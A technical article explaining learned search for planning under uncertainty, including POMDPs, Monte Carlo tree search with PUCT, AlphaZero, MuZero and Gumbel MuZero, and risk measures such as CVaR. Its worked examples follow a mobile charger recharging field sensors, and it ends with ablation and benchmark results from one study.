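# Learned search for planning under uncertainty: neural networks that propose action sequences and planners that check them

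## The planning problem and the division of work between network and planner

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. To compare courses of action, a planner needs a model that predicts how the world responds to an action and a way to score the result. The main difficulty is that many real problems offer far more courses of action than a computer can examine in the time available. Learned search addresses this by dividing the work. A neural network trained on past or simulated decisions proposes a few promising actions, and the planner simulates and compares only those.

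### One decision

In one example of the planning problem, 250 battery-powered sensors are scattered over a field one kilometre square, and a robot vehicle called a mobile charger recharges them wirelessly. The charger moves at 5 metres a second and, when it stops, charges every sensor within 30 metres at once. All the sensors drain in the meantime, and any sensor whose battery reaches zero fails permanently. The charger's own battery is also finite, so it must sometimes return to a base station.

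Tao and Wang (2026), in *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces*, simulated this system and built the charger's list of candidate stops from the geometry: the sensors' own positions, midpoints between neighbours, points where the 30-metre circles around two neighbours cross, and the centres of small circles that enclose three sensors. The list has about 1,125 entries at the first decision and changes as sensors die. The charger chooses a stop every 403 seconds on average, or roughly 74 times in a simulated run of 30,000 seconds.

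In standard terms, the *state* in this example is everything that affects what happens next: where the sensors are, how much charge each one has, where the charger is, how full its battery is, and the time. An *action* is the choice of one stop. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, for instance one point for each sensor still working at the end. The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

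Tao and Wang give their planner the exact charge of every sensor. We can change their example, probably bringing it closer to a real field, by having charge levels arrive as radio reports, some of which are wrong. The planner then has *observations* instead of the state, and the best it can do is keep a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states given everything observed so far.

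Updating a belief takes two steps. Consider a single sensor that is either nearly empty or fine, and let the belief start at a 20% probability of nearly empty. While the charger drives, a sensor that was fine has a 12.5% chance of running low, which raises the figure to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. Then a report of "low" arrives. If a nearly empty sensor sends that report 90% of the time and a healthy one sends it by mistake 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. In general, after action a and observation o, the new belief b′ in a state s′ is

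b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where T gives the probability of moving from one state to another and O the probability of an observation. The sum is the driving step and the factor in front of it is the report.

A planning problem that has all these parts is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), a paper on planning for safety-critical tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, defines a POMDP by seven items: the states, the actions, the observations, the transition model T, the reward model, the observation model O and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

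A planner can treat the belief itself as the state, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary decision process in which nothing is hidden. However, beliefs are much bigger objects than states. With 250 sensors that are each either low or fine, a belief must spread probability over 2²⁵⁰ combinations, so practical planners keep an approximation, such as a few hundred sampled states. Working with beliefs lets the planner value information. For example, it can find by simulation that driving past a doubtful cluster of sensors may be worth the detour just to get clearer reports.

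### Why a planner cannot try everything

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the planner considers carrying out. With |A| actions to choose from at each step, there are |A|ᴰ plans of D steps. For the charger, planning three stops ahead gives 1,125³, or about 1.4 billion, possible plans. This treats the nearly constant list of stops as fixed.

Tao and Wang's simulator takes about 20 milliseconds on one processor core to simulate each stop. At that rate, simulating a complete tree of three-stop plans would take about 330 days, but the decision is due in under seven minutes. Random outcomes add to the time because the planner must simulate each plan many times to get a decent average.

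Now let a *proposal network* narrow the choice to 32 stops at each step. The count falls to 32³ = 32,768 plans. That is a reduction by a factor of more than 40,000, and it still isn't enough: the simulations would take about eleven minutes. Tao and Wang allow their planner 2,048 simulated stops per decision, which takes about 42 seconds. So the network solves the larger part of the problem, and there remains the question of how to spread 2,048 simulations over a tree with 32,768 ends. (A network may also propose short fixed sequences of actions, or *macro-actions*, so that one choice covers several steps.)

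The network gives each of the 1,125 stops a probability. The program then draws 32 times from those probabilities, with repeats allowed, which usually leaves between 24 and 32 distinct stops for the planner to consider. As a precaution, the program spreads 5% of the drawing probability equally over all the stops, whatever the network's output. Even so, a stop to which the network gives practically no probability has only about a one in 700 chance (32 × 0.05 / 1,125) of entering the set at any given decision. If the best stop isn't in the set, the planner will not choose it, however many simulations it runs.

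The reason to simulate is that the value of a stop usually depends on the stops that follow. A long drive to a far corner is worthwhile if several dying sensors lie near the way back, but wasteful if the next stop has to be at the opposite end of the field. A network that outputs one number per stop has to account for all these possibilities in that number. Skipping the planner and sending the charger straight to the stop the network scores highest would take far less computation, and only experiments can show whether simulation improves the results enough to justify the difference.

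### Tree search and the PUCT rule

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the present. Its nodes are beliefs (or states, if the planner can observe them), and its branches are actions. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Selection. Start at the root and walk down the tree, picking one action at each node by a fixed rule, until the walk leaves the part of the tree that already exists.
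2. Expansion. Simulate the last action picked and add the resulting belief as a new node.
3. Simulation. Estimate the value of the new node. Older programs played random actions to the end and looked at the result. Newer ones take the estimate from a *value network*, a neural network that predicts future reward directly.
4. Backpropagation. Carry the estimate back up the path to the root, together with any rewards collected on the way, and update two numbers on each branch: how many simulations have gone through it, N(b,a), and the average value they found, Q(b,a).

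When the budget runs out, the planner carries out one action at the root. Tao and Wang's planner takes the most visited action rather than the one with the highest average score. A high average can come from two lucky simulations, but the selection rule sends many simulations only to branches that keep scoring well.

The whole character of the search lies in that selection rule. The common choice is PUCT, which picks the action with the highest

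Q̄(b,a) + c · P(b,a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b,a))

Here P(b,a) is the probability that the proposal network gives the action, N(b) is the number of simulations that have passed through the node, and c is a constant (1.5 for Tao and Wang). The second term is a bonus. It is large for actions that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks with each visit. Q̄ is the average value after rescaling, so that the lowest value anywhere in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

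Q̄ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

This worked example has three proposed stops. The values are the predicted shares of sensors that survive, and range from 0.40 to 0.50 across the tree. Nine simulations have passed through the root, so √N(b) = 3.

| Stop | Visits | P | Average Q | Rescaled Q̄ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
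| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The tenth simulation goes to B, which has the best average and only two visits. Suppose it returns 0.41. B's average drops to (0.47 + 0.47 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.45, or 0.50 after rescaling, and its bonus drops because it now has three visits. The new totals are 1.01 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.64 for C, so the eleventh simulation goes to A. If it returns 0.46, in line with A's average, the totals become 0.97, 0.87 and 0.65, and A is chosen again. C's bonus keeps growing with √N(b) while the others are visited, and if A and B hold their averages, C gets its second visit at the thirty-second simulation.

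Before rescaling, the three averages differ by at most 0.03, while the bonuses differ by over 0.2. A search on the raw numbers would mostly follow the bonus, and therefore the network, and the simulated results would hardly matter.

The example also shows how the search can correct the network. As visits accumulate, the bonus fades and the measured averages take over, so a poor proposal wastes some simulations but does not necessarily spoil the decision. The averages still depend on the accuracy of the estimates at the ends of the branches. In Tao and Wang's system, the branches end 2.19 stops ahead on average and never more than five, in a run of about 74 stops. The value network estimates everything beyond that. On situations held out from its training, its predictions of final survival were off by 0.026 on average, about six or seven sensors in 250, which is as large as the gaps between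 the three stops in the table. When the planner compares the stops, these errors cancel out only if they affect every stop equally.

### From random playouts to learned models

Tree search of this kind dates from 2006. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) scored positions in the board game Go by averaging the outcomes of random continuations, and used the same simulations to decide where to grow the tree. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad. In the same year, *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the selection rule UCT. It is based on the theory of bandit problems, which asks how a gambler should divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. PUCT is a later version of UCT that uses a network's probabilities in the bonus. *Mastering the game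 of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which added neural networks to the tree search: "policy networks" to suggest moves and "value networks" to judge positions. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a year later, needed no human games. One network outputs both the move probabilities p and the value v, and it learns from games the program plays against itself, by minimising

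(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result z (−1, 0 or +1). The second pulls the move probabilities towards π, the shares in which the search distributed its visits. So the search improves on the network's proposals, the network learns to imitate the improved version, and the next search starts from there. At chess AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion program it played, and did not lose one of their 100 games. The recipe is general but its products are not: a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

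AlphaZero used the rules of the game to simulate moves. A planner for a charger in a real field or a robot in a kitchen has no such rules, so it may have to use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans this way using three learned functions. The first turns the observations so far into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third estimates move probabilities and a value from an internal state. The tree search uses the second function in place of a simulator. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator for them.

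MuZero's network is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so its internal states need not resemble the world. As a side effect, the search can explore sequences that could not occur in the real game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, and a branch can continue past the end of the game. The method relies on the network having learned to give sensible outputs in these cases. The model in this version is also deterministic, so a branch cannot split on a chance event.

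Errors also accumulate along a branch. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all ten steps of a ten-step future correctly about 60% of the time.

### Searching over whole plans, and planning again

Tree search needs a list of actions to branch on, but some actions are quantities. Suppose the charger's next three stops are fixed and the planner must choose how many seconds to spend at each. A plan is then three numbers, and tree search would have to divide each number's range into steps. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) works on the numbers directly. It samples many plans at random around a starting guess, simulates each one, and keeps the few that score best. It then moves the guess to the average of those few, sets the sampling spread to match theirs, and samples again.

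Suppose the first guess for one of the three numbers is 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 100, and the planner draws six samples of 150, 230, 290, 340, 410 and 480 seconds. If 340 and 410 score best, the next round uses their mean of 375 seconds and their standard deviation of 35. After a handful of rounds the samples are close together and the planner stops. Real uses take hundreds of samples a round, because keeping only two samples out of six can easily narrow the search around the wrong value. A proposal network can supply the first guess, so the planner can skip the early rounds.

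The cross-entropy method (CEM) scores complete plans and doesn't use the statistics stored in a search tree, so it will work with any model that can be run forward. It also doesn't distinguish good plans from plans that the model overrates. If the world model is too optimistic about dwell times near 400 seconds, the samples will move to 400 seconds.

A fixed sequence of actions takes no account of what the charger will learn on the way. The usual remedy is *replanning*, in which the charger carries out only the first action of a sequence, and the planner then uses the new observations to update its belief and plan again. Tao and Wang's planner makes a new choice after each stop, and MuZero runs a new search at each time step. With replanning, a model can be quite wrong about the fourth stop without doing harm, provided that it ranks the first one correctly, because the planner will have new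 data before it has to choose the fourth. However, replanning cannot bring back a sensor that died in the meantime, and where one wrong action does permanent damage, the first plan has to be good enough on its own.

### Measures of risk

A planner that maximises expected reward optimises only the average outcome, which is not enough for many uses. For example, if one of the 250 sensors monitors a gas valve, that sensor must not stop working.

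The most direct measure is the *failure probability*. Someone names a set of failures, here every state in which the valve sensor is dead, and the measure is the probability that at least one of them occurs at any point while the charger follows a given way of choosing actions. A *chance constraint* then sets a limit Δ:

maximise expected reward, subject to Pr(failure at some step) ≤ Δ

The older practice is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each failure and tune the penalty until the behaviour looks safe enough. Moss and colleagues prefer a constraint on the probability of failure because requirements in aviation and finance are often stated that way.

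Failure probabilities build up over a run. If p is the chance of failing at this step and p′ the chance of failing later, and the two are independent, the total chance of failure is p + (1 − p)p′. A risk of one in a thousand at each of the charger's 74 decisions adds up to about 7% over the run.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, regardless of severity. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures severity as the average loss in a given worst fraction of outcomes. Here are two hypothetical plans for the charger, with loss measured in dead sensors.

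| | Steady plan | Gambling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 80% of cases | 9 | 5 |
| Loss in another 10% | 12 | 12 |
| Loss in the last 10% | 16 | 48 |
| Mean loss | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of losing more than 15 | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 14 | 30 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 16 | 48 |

A planner that minimises the mean loss has no reason to choose between them. Neither has one that obeys a chance constraint of 10% on losing more than 15 sensors, since both plans pass. CVaR separates them at once. The fraction is a choice: at 100% CVaR is simply the mean, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. (Many authors label it from the other end and write 0.9 for the worst 10%.)

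A planner has fewer samples for estimating tail risk than for estimating mean loss. If it simulates a plan 100 times, it estimates the mean loss from all 100 outcomes but the CVaR at 10% from only the ten worst. If a disaster happens on average once in 500 runs, the 100 simulations will usually miss it.

The table gives the probabilities, but a working planner has to obtain them, increasingly from a neural network. In ConstrainedZero, a planner built by Moss and colleagues, the network outputs move probabilities, a value, and a predicted probability of failure. This last output is a *risk estimate*, which the planner uses to decide which plans are safe enough to consider.

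### Two questions

Experiments that remove either the network or the planner can show fairly directly whether the combination finds better plans than the network alone or a good hand-written rule, and whether the improvement justifies the computing time. It is harder to determine whether the planner's check is still meaningful when the score it checks is itself a learned estimate, because a search for the plan with the lowest estimated risk also tends to find the plans whose risk the estimate gets most wrong.

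## Mathematical results on searching only the proposed actions

A planner that measures the value of every simulated action without error still cannot choose an action the network did not propose. Its loss on one decision is the value of the best action overall minus the value of the best proposed action. How often that loss is small depends on how the network distributes probability over actions.

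### The chance that the set contains a good action

Call an action good if its value is close enough to the best for the purpose at hand, and let q be the probability that a single draw lands on a good action. One draw misses with probability 1 − q, and K independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)ᴷ, so

Pr(at least one good action in K draws) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

The mobile charger's planner draws K = 32 times from about 1,125 stops. If ten of the stops are good, each uniform draw has probability q = 10/1,125 of picking one, and the planner has about a 25% chance of finding at least one. If it draws from a network that puts 20% of its probability on those ten stops, that chance rises to more than 99.9%, although about four in five draws are still other stops. A 95% chance of finding a good stop requires 336 uniform draws but only 14 from the network.

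The length of the list doesn't appear in the formula, so a list of a million stops is no harder to search than one of 1,125, provided the network keeps 20% of its probability on good ones. But a confident network that is wrong does worse than no network. If it gives the ten good stops almost no probability, the chance of success falls to 1.4%, even with Tao and Wang's 5% precaution.

These chances multiply when the planner looks several decisions ahead. If a good plan needs a good stop at each of three successive decisions, and the planner draws again at each one, uniform draws include a good stop at all three about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 99.8% for the network's draws.

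The formula does not measure how much a miss matters. The best of 32 uniform draws ranks, on average, about 34th out of 1,125. That rank is acceptable if fifty stops are nearly as good as the best, but very bad if only one stop can save the sensor on the gas valve.

### Correcting for the way the actions were drawn

The PUCT rule needs a probability for each action in the set. The network's own probabilities would count its preferences twice: an action with double the probability would enter the set about twice as often and then also receive double the bonus. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, derived a correction for Sampled MuZero, a version of MuZero that searches over sampled actions. It gives PUCT a probability proportional to

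(β̂(a) / β(a)) · π(a)

where π(a) is the network's probability, β(a) is the probability of drawing the action, and β̂(a) is the share of the K draws that actually landed on it. In this small case, a planner makes four uniform draws from three actions:

| Action | Network π | Draws | β̂ | β | (β̂/β) · π | Corrected prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
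| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.075 | 0.08 |

The network rates A twice as highly as B, but the search starts with equal priors for the two because B happened to be drawn twice. In about 20% of cases, four draws miss A altogether, which leaves it with a prior of zero.

The errors don't average out either. Over all 81 possible sequences of four draws, A's corrected prior averages 0.53 instead of 0.6. The average is exactly 0.6 before the last step, which rescales the three numbers to add up to 1, so the rescaling causes the bias. Tao and Wang's planner uses this correction, and they explicitly don't claim that it is unbiased for a finite number of draws.

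Hubert and colleagues proved that as K grows without limit, averages computed from the sampled actions approach those that an improved policy over the whole action space would give. The variance of the error shrinks as σ²/K, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The constant σ² is large when the improved policy favours actions that are seldom sampled, which is also when the planner most needs representative samples. Because these results describe the limit of large K, they guarantee little at K = 32.

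If the actions are drawn directly from the network's policy, β equals π and the corrected prior is β̂, the share of draws each action received. When most of the actions in the set were drawn only once, that prior is nearly uniform. The network then influences the search almost entirely through which actions are in the set.

In practice, small samples did better than the theorem requires. Hubert and colleagues trained Sampled MuZero on full-size Go, which has 362 moves, using 15, 25, 50 or 100 draws per position. With 50 draws, it came close to a version that considered every move. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 18 actions, two draws were too few and three were nearly enough. Each setting had a single training run. Training probably helps, because every game brings new draws and the network shifts probability towards the actions that came out best in earlier searches, which raises q.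 A planner making a single unfamiliar decision has only the draws for that decision.

### A guarantee from few simulations

Even with the best action available, a search can return something worse than the network would have chosen without it. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, define an improvement over the network by the condition

E[q(chosen action)] ≥ Σₐ π(a) · q(a)

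where q(a) now stands for the value of action a. The right-hand side is the average result of drawing an action from the network and carrying it out with no search at all.

Their counterexample has three actions, A, B and C, worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. PUCT with two simulations, counting unvisited actions as worth 0, earns 0. It visits A first because A has the largest bonus, and since that visit halves A's bonus, it visits B second. Both return 0, and the planner carries out one of them. C gets its first visit only on the fourth simulation. AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root so that actions with low probabilities get visits, but the noise can also make the probabilities worse when they were already right.

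Gumbel MuZero, the program that Danihelka and colleagues built, chooses differently:

1. For each action, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, by computing −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the n actions with the highest g(a) + log π(a).
3. Simulate each of them to get its value q(a).
4. Carry out the kept action with the highest g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

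With Gumbel noise, the action with the highest g(a) + log π(a) is an exact random draw from π, and the top n are n draws without replacement. Call the top action from step 2 a₀. A planner that carried out a₀ would perform exactly as well as the network alone. Step 4 may pick another action, a₁. Since a₀ scored at least as high as a₁ before the σ terms were added, and a₁ scores at least as high as a₀ afterwards, σ(q(a₁)) must be at least σ(q(a₀)). So a₁ is worth at least as much as a₀. This holds for every draw of the noise, and therefore on average. The proof depends on using the same g in steps 2 and 4.

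In the three-action example with n = 2, C enters the set 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough that values outweigh noise, the planner earns about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the network and 0 for PUCT. By the coverage formula, two independent draws would include C only 36% of the time, so part of the gain comes from drawing without replacement.

If outcomes are random, one simulation per action is not enough. Gumbel MuZero then uses *sequential halving*, which simulates the kept actions in rounds and drops the worse half after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, there are four rounds of 50 simulations. Each action gets about three in the first round, and the last two get 25 each. The algorithms PUCT is based on are designed to keep total losses low across all simulations, but simulated losses do no harm, and only the final choice matters at the root.

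On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a provable improvement like Gumbel MuZero's is unusual among variants of tree search, many of which are essentially heuristics.

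The guarantee only compares the search with sampling an action from the network, whereas many systems without search take the network's top action. If A had been the best of the three actions, always choosing A would have beaten the Gumbel search, which leaves A out of its set 16% of the time. The proof also assumes that the q(a) from step 3 are the true values of the actions.

### Continuous actions and very large sets

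When actions are quantities, such as dwell times or steering angles, no finite set of draws is likely to contain the exact best one. The coverage formula still applies, with q as the probability of drawing a nearly best action. *Progressive widening* grows the set during the search by allowing a node about k·Nᵅ actions after N visits, with α between 0 and 1, and adding a newly sampled action each time the limit rises. With k = 1 and α = ½, 100 visits allow ten actions and 400 allow twenty. *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025) notes that widening the action set isn't enough where the same action can lead to different next states. *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025) describes the usual extension, double progressive widening, which also limits how many sampled outcomes the tree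 keeps.

Convergence is difficult to prove because the value recorded at a node keeps shifting as the search below it improves. For this reason, HOOT, a 2011 algorithm that repeatedly splits the range of actions and samples the promising parts more, had no convergence guarantee. POLY-HOOT provided one in 2020 for problems without chance events. Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended the result to random outcomes, showing that the expected error after n simulations is at most of order n^(−ζ), with ζ below ½. Guaranteeing ten times the accuracy with this bound therefore takes more than a hundred times the simulations. The proof also assumes that values fall off gradually around the best action, which is false when the best steering angle only just clears an obstacle.

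When actions have random outcomes, *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) gives a way to calculate how many simulations are enough for a nearly optimal choice with a stated probability. The calculation requires an estimate of the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other action, but a planner rarely has this estimate before it searches.

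When several agents act together, or one robot has many joints, there are too many possible actions to list. *NonZero* (2026) gives a search for joint actions whose cumulative shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), whatever the number of dimensions. However, it measures the shortfall against local maxima, which are joint actions that no small change improves. Two chargers could settle on the worse of two pairs of stops because reaching the better pair requires both to move at once.

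*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) divides each joint's range into V bins and has the network give probabilities for every joint separately. This can make good complete actions rare. By the coverage formula, if each of 21 joints independently has an even chance of landing well, a complete action is good about once in two million draws. The method therefore searches in rounds. Each round shifts probability towards the winner and its neighbouring bins, keeps the winner in the set and draws K − 1 new candidates. With a fixed scoring function, the best score in the set cannot fall from one round to the next. The paper describes this as a guarantee of retention, not of steadily improving performance, because the value estimates change during learning. Using bins loses little by comparison. On a scale from −1 to 1, the nearest bin centre is at most 1/V away per joint, and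 if the value changes gradually, the loss shrinks as V grows.

### What a fixed sequence cannot use

Macro-actions reduce the search by shortening the tree. He, Brunskill and Roy (2010) point out in *PUMA* that choosing among |Ã| macro-actions of length L leaves |Ã|^(H/L) plans of H steps, compared with |A|ᴴ when choosing single actions. With eight choices at each decision and 12 steps, four-step macro-actions cut the number of plans from 69 billion to 512. However, the planner cannot respond to what it observes during a macro-action until that macro-action ends.

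In one example, a charger has two steps left. Ten sensors are about to fail, and they are equally likely to be all in an eastern cluster or all in a western one. The charger can drive to a crossroads, where it gets a radio report that identifies the right cluster 90% of the time, and then drive to one of the clusters. It can instead take a two-step northern route that is certain to save six other sensors.

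| Plan | Sensors saved on average |
|---|---|
| Crossroads, then east | 5 |
| Crossroads, then west | 5 |
| Crossroads, then whichever cluster the report names | 9 |
| Northern route | 6 |

A planner restricted to fixed sequences never considers the third plan. It picks the northern route, which saves three fewer sensors on average than the third plan would. Replanning after the first step does not help, because by then the charger has gone north. If the northern route saved only four sensors, the planner would choose the crossroads, expecting to save five, and would then save nine by replanning after the charger received the report. Replanning therefore lets the charger use information it happens to receive, but the planner still undervalues actions that gather information.

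In general, if V(o,a) is the value of taking second action a after observation o,

maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o) · V(o,a) ≤ Σₒ Pr(o) · maxₐ V(o,a)

On the left, the planner fixes the second action in advance, and on the right, it chooses that action after seeing the observation. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every observation, so macro-actions lose nothing in stretches where no observation would change the decision.

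The PUMA planner reduces the loss gradually. It branches on observations at the end of each macro-action. If time remains, it halves the macro-action nearest the root and searches again, keeping the longer version for comparison. He et al. proved that with unlimited time and enough sampled observations, the result comes within γ^(H+1) · r_max / (1 − γ) of optimal, where r_max is the largest one-step reward. For γ = 0.95 and H = 50, that is about 1.5 times r_max, while the maximum total discounted reward is 20 times r_max. By that point, however, every macro-action has shrunk to a single action, so the planner is searching the full tree that macro-actions were supposed to avoid.

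The same loss affects networks that output several actions at a time. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) gives a worst-case result where a network is nearly optimal if the agent carries out only the first action of each sequence before requesting another, but not if the agent completes each sequence. Fixed sequences are harmless when there is nothing to observe along the way, as when planning a delivery route from a known map. For such problems, *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) extends the Gumbel argument to complete sequences by applying it to the network's probabilities at each step in turn.

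### Values that are right, or right on average

These results all assume that the planner compares true values or unbiased estimates of them. With estimates in place of true values, every step of the Gumbel proof still holds, but the proof shows only that the chosen action has a higher *estimated* value. If the search in the three-action example estimates 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, it takes A whenever A is in the set. It earns about 0.16, less than the 0.2 from drawing an action with no search.

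Longer branches give limited protection against errors in the value estimates at their ends. In Dam's analysis, such an error reaches the root multiplied by at most γᴰ, where γ is the discount factor and D is the depth. With γ = 0.99 and branches five steps deep, γᴰ is about 0.95, so up to 95% of the error can reach the root, and running more simulations does not reduce it.

When action values are exact, the best rule for a single decision is to take the action with the highest value, but when they are approximate, the best rule depends on how one chooses to account for uncertainty. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying each action's estimated advantage over the network's average by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the variance expected among true advantages. An advantage of 0.10 with σ² three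 times τ² shrinks to 0.025, which ranks it below an advantage of 0.06 with σ² equal to τ², which shrinks to 0.03. The rule improved aggregate results for Gumbel AlphaZero in 9×9 Go and chess.

The derivation still assumes that errors average zero and are independent across actions. A value network that overrates every stop in one corner of the field violates both assumptions, and if its estimates there vary little, the rule hardly shrinks them.

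## Experiments with networks that propose one action at a time

The proofs don't show whether search is worth the computation when real networks supply the values. The most direct test is an *ablation*, in which researchers replace either the network or the search in a complete system with something trivial, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much worse the results get.

### The charging planner

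Tao and Wang ran this test on the mobile charger. Their planner, LP-BTS (Learned-Prior Budgeted Tree Search), runs PUCT over 32 draws from the proposal network, with the correction for sampling and a budget of 2,048 simulated stops. The value network estimates final survival at the end of each branch. To build the list of stops, LP-BTS combines each living sensor only with its eight nearest neighbours and merges stops that round to the same point.

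Both networks are tiny by current standards, with about 40,000 and 31,000 parameters. They treat the sensors as points in a graph, where each sensor receives information from its twelve nearest neighbours. The proposal network then scores each stop using information from the sensors around it. Because it has no fixed set of outputs, the same trained network worked on lists of 736 to 2,813 stops.

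Tao and Wang first trained the proposal network to imitate an expert planner they had written, a small tree search with hand-made rules for urgency and for judging positions. They recorded the expert's decisions over 120 simulated runs and trained the network to put half its probability on the stop the expert chose and to divide the other half among the expert's other candidates. They then used the network in LP-BTS for 40 runs and retrained it on how those searches had distributed their visits.

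That second stage, one iteration of the AlphaZero loop, made no measurable difference. The share of sensors that survived changed by −0.0012 (95% confidence interval −0.0108 to +0.0096). The network's skill therefore seems to come mostly from imitating the hand-written expert.

### Removing the network or the search

Tao and Wang ran their ablations on ten simulated scenarios, comparing each reduced version with the full system on the same scenarios.

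| Version | Change in surviving share | 95% interval | Sensors out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over uniformly drawn stops | −0.088 | −0.099 to −0.076 | −22 |
| Network's top choice, no search | −0.014 | −0.023 to −0.004 | −3.5 |

With uniform draws, the planner did worse in all ten scenarios, even though it kept its 2,048 simulations and its value network. The 32 draws cover at most 2.8% of the list, so uniform draws often miss the good stops, as the coverage formula predicts.

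Removing the search hurt performance much less than removing the network. The version without search was worse in six scenarios, better in three and about equal in one, and its charger drove 23% farther. The two rows imply that the network alone beats the search alone by about seven percentage points.

The 1.4 points reflect more than the search. Without search, the system takes the stop the network ranks highest among all 1,125 instead of choosing from 32 draws, and it does not use the value network. The figure therefore combines the contributions of search and the value network, minus any loss from sampling. Tao and Wang did not measure the value network's contribution separately.

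Varying the number of simulations gives a better idea of where the gain comes from.

| Simulated stops per decision | Surviving share | Mean depth of branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4324 | – |
| 32 | 0.4332 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 0.4368 | 1.40 |
| 128 | 0.4452 | 1.68 |
| 512 | 0.4460 | 2.07 |
| 2,048 | 0.4464 | 2.19 |

With 32 simulations, the planner tries each proposed stop roughly once and uses the value network to evaluate the resulting state. This one-step lookahead gives no measurable improvement over the network's first choice. The first clear gain comes at 128 simulations, when 78% of the simulated stops are at least two stops ahead. Increasing the computation another sixteenfold adds 0.0012, which is well within the noise.

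Another measurement by Tao and Wang may explain why the second stop matters so much. They ranked the same candidate stops twice, each time with a different fixed rule for choosing the later stops. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.007, so a stop's quality under one rule was almost no help in predicting its quality under the other. This result favours search because a search can check at least the next step. The measurement covered only short horizons and two rules, and Tao and Wang don't take it as proof that a network could never learn the task.

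Searches with 1,024 and 2,048 simulations chose the same first stop in only six of the ten scenarios, but survival was practically the same. Apparently, several stops are often about equally good, which makes the task easier for a planner that considers only 32 stops.

### The sealed test

An ablation can show that a system needs each of its parts, but not that it outperforms a much simpler system. For the main comparison, Tao and Wang fixed the methods, the statistics and the rules of interpretation in advance, then generated 30 new scenarios and ran every method on them. The strongest competing method was HQARRF-SC, a scheduler from their earlier work. It divides the field into zones, estimates which zone is most at risk, and steers the charger as if sensors low on energy attracted it. It uses a small table of values, which it updates during the run, instead of a neural network.

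| Method | Surviving share | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| LP-BTS | 0.4545 | 41.8 s |
| HQARRF-SC | 0.4480 | 35 ms |
| Sensors closest to dying first | 0.4048 | 0.2 ms |
| OTM3DQN (network, no search) | 0.4016 | 4.8 ms |
| RMP-RL-cell (network, no search) | 0.3316 | 3.8 ms |
| Charger never moves | 0.3093 | – |

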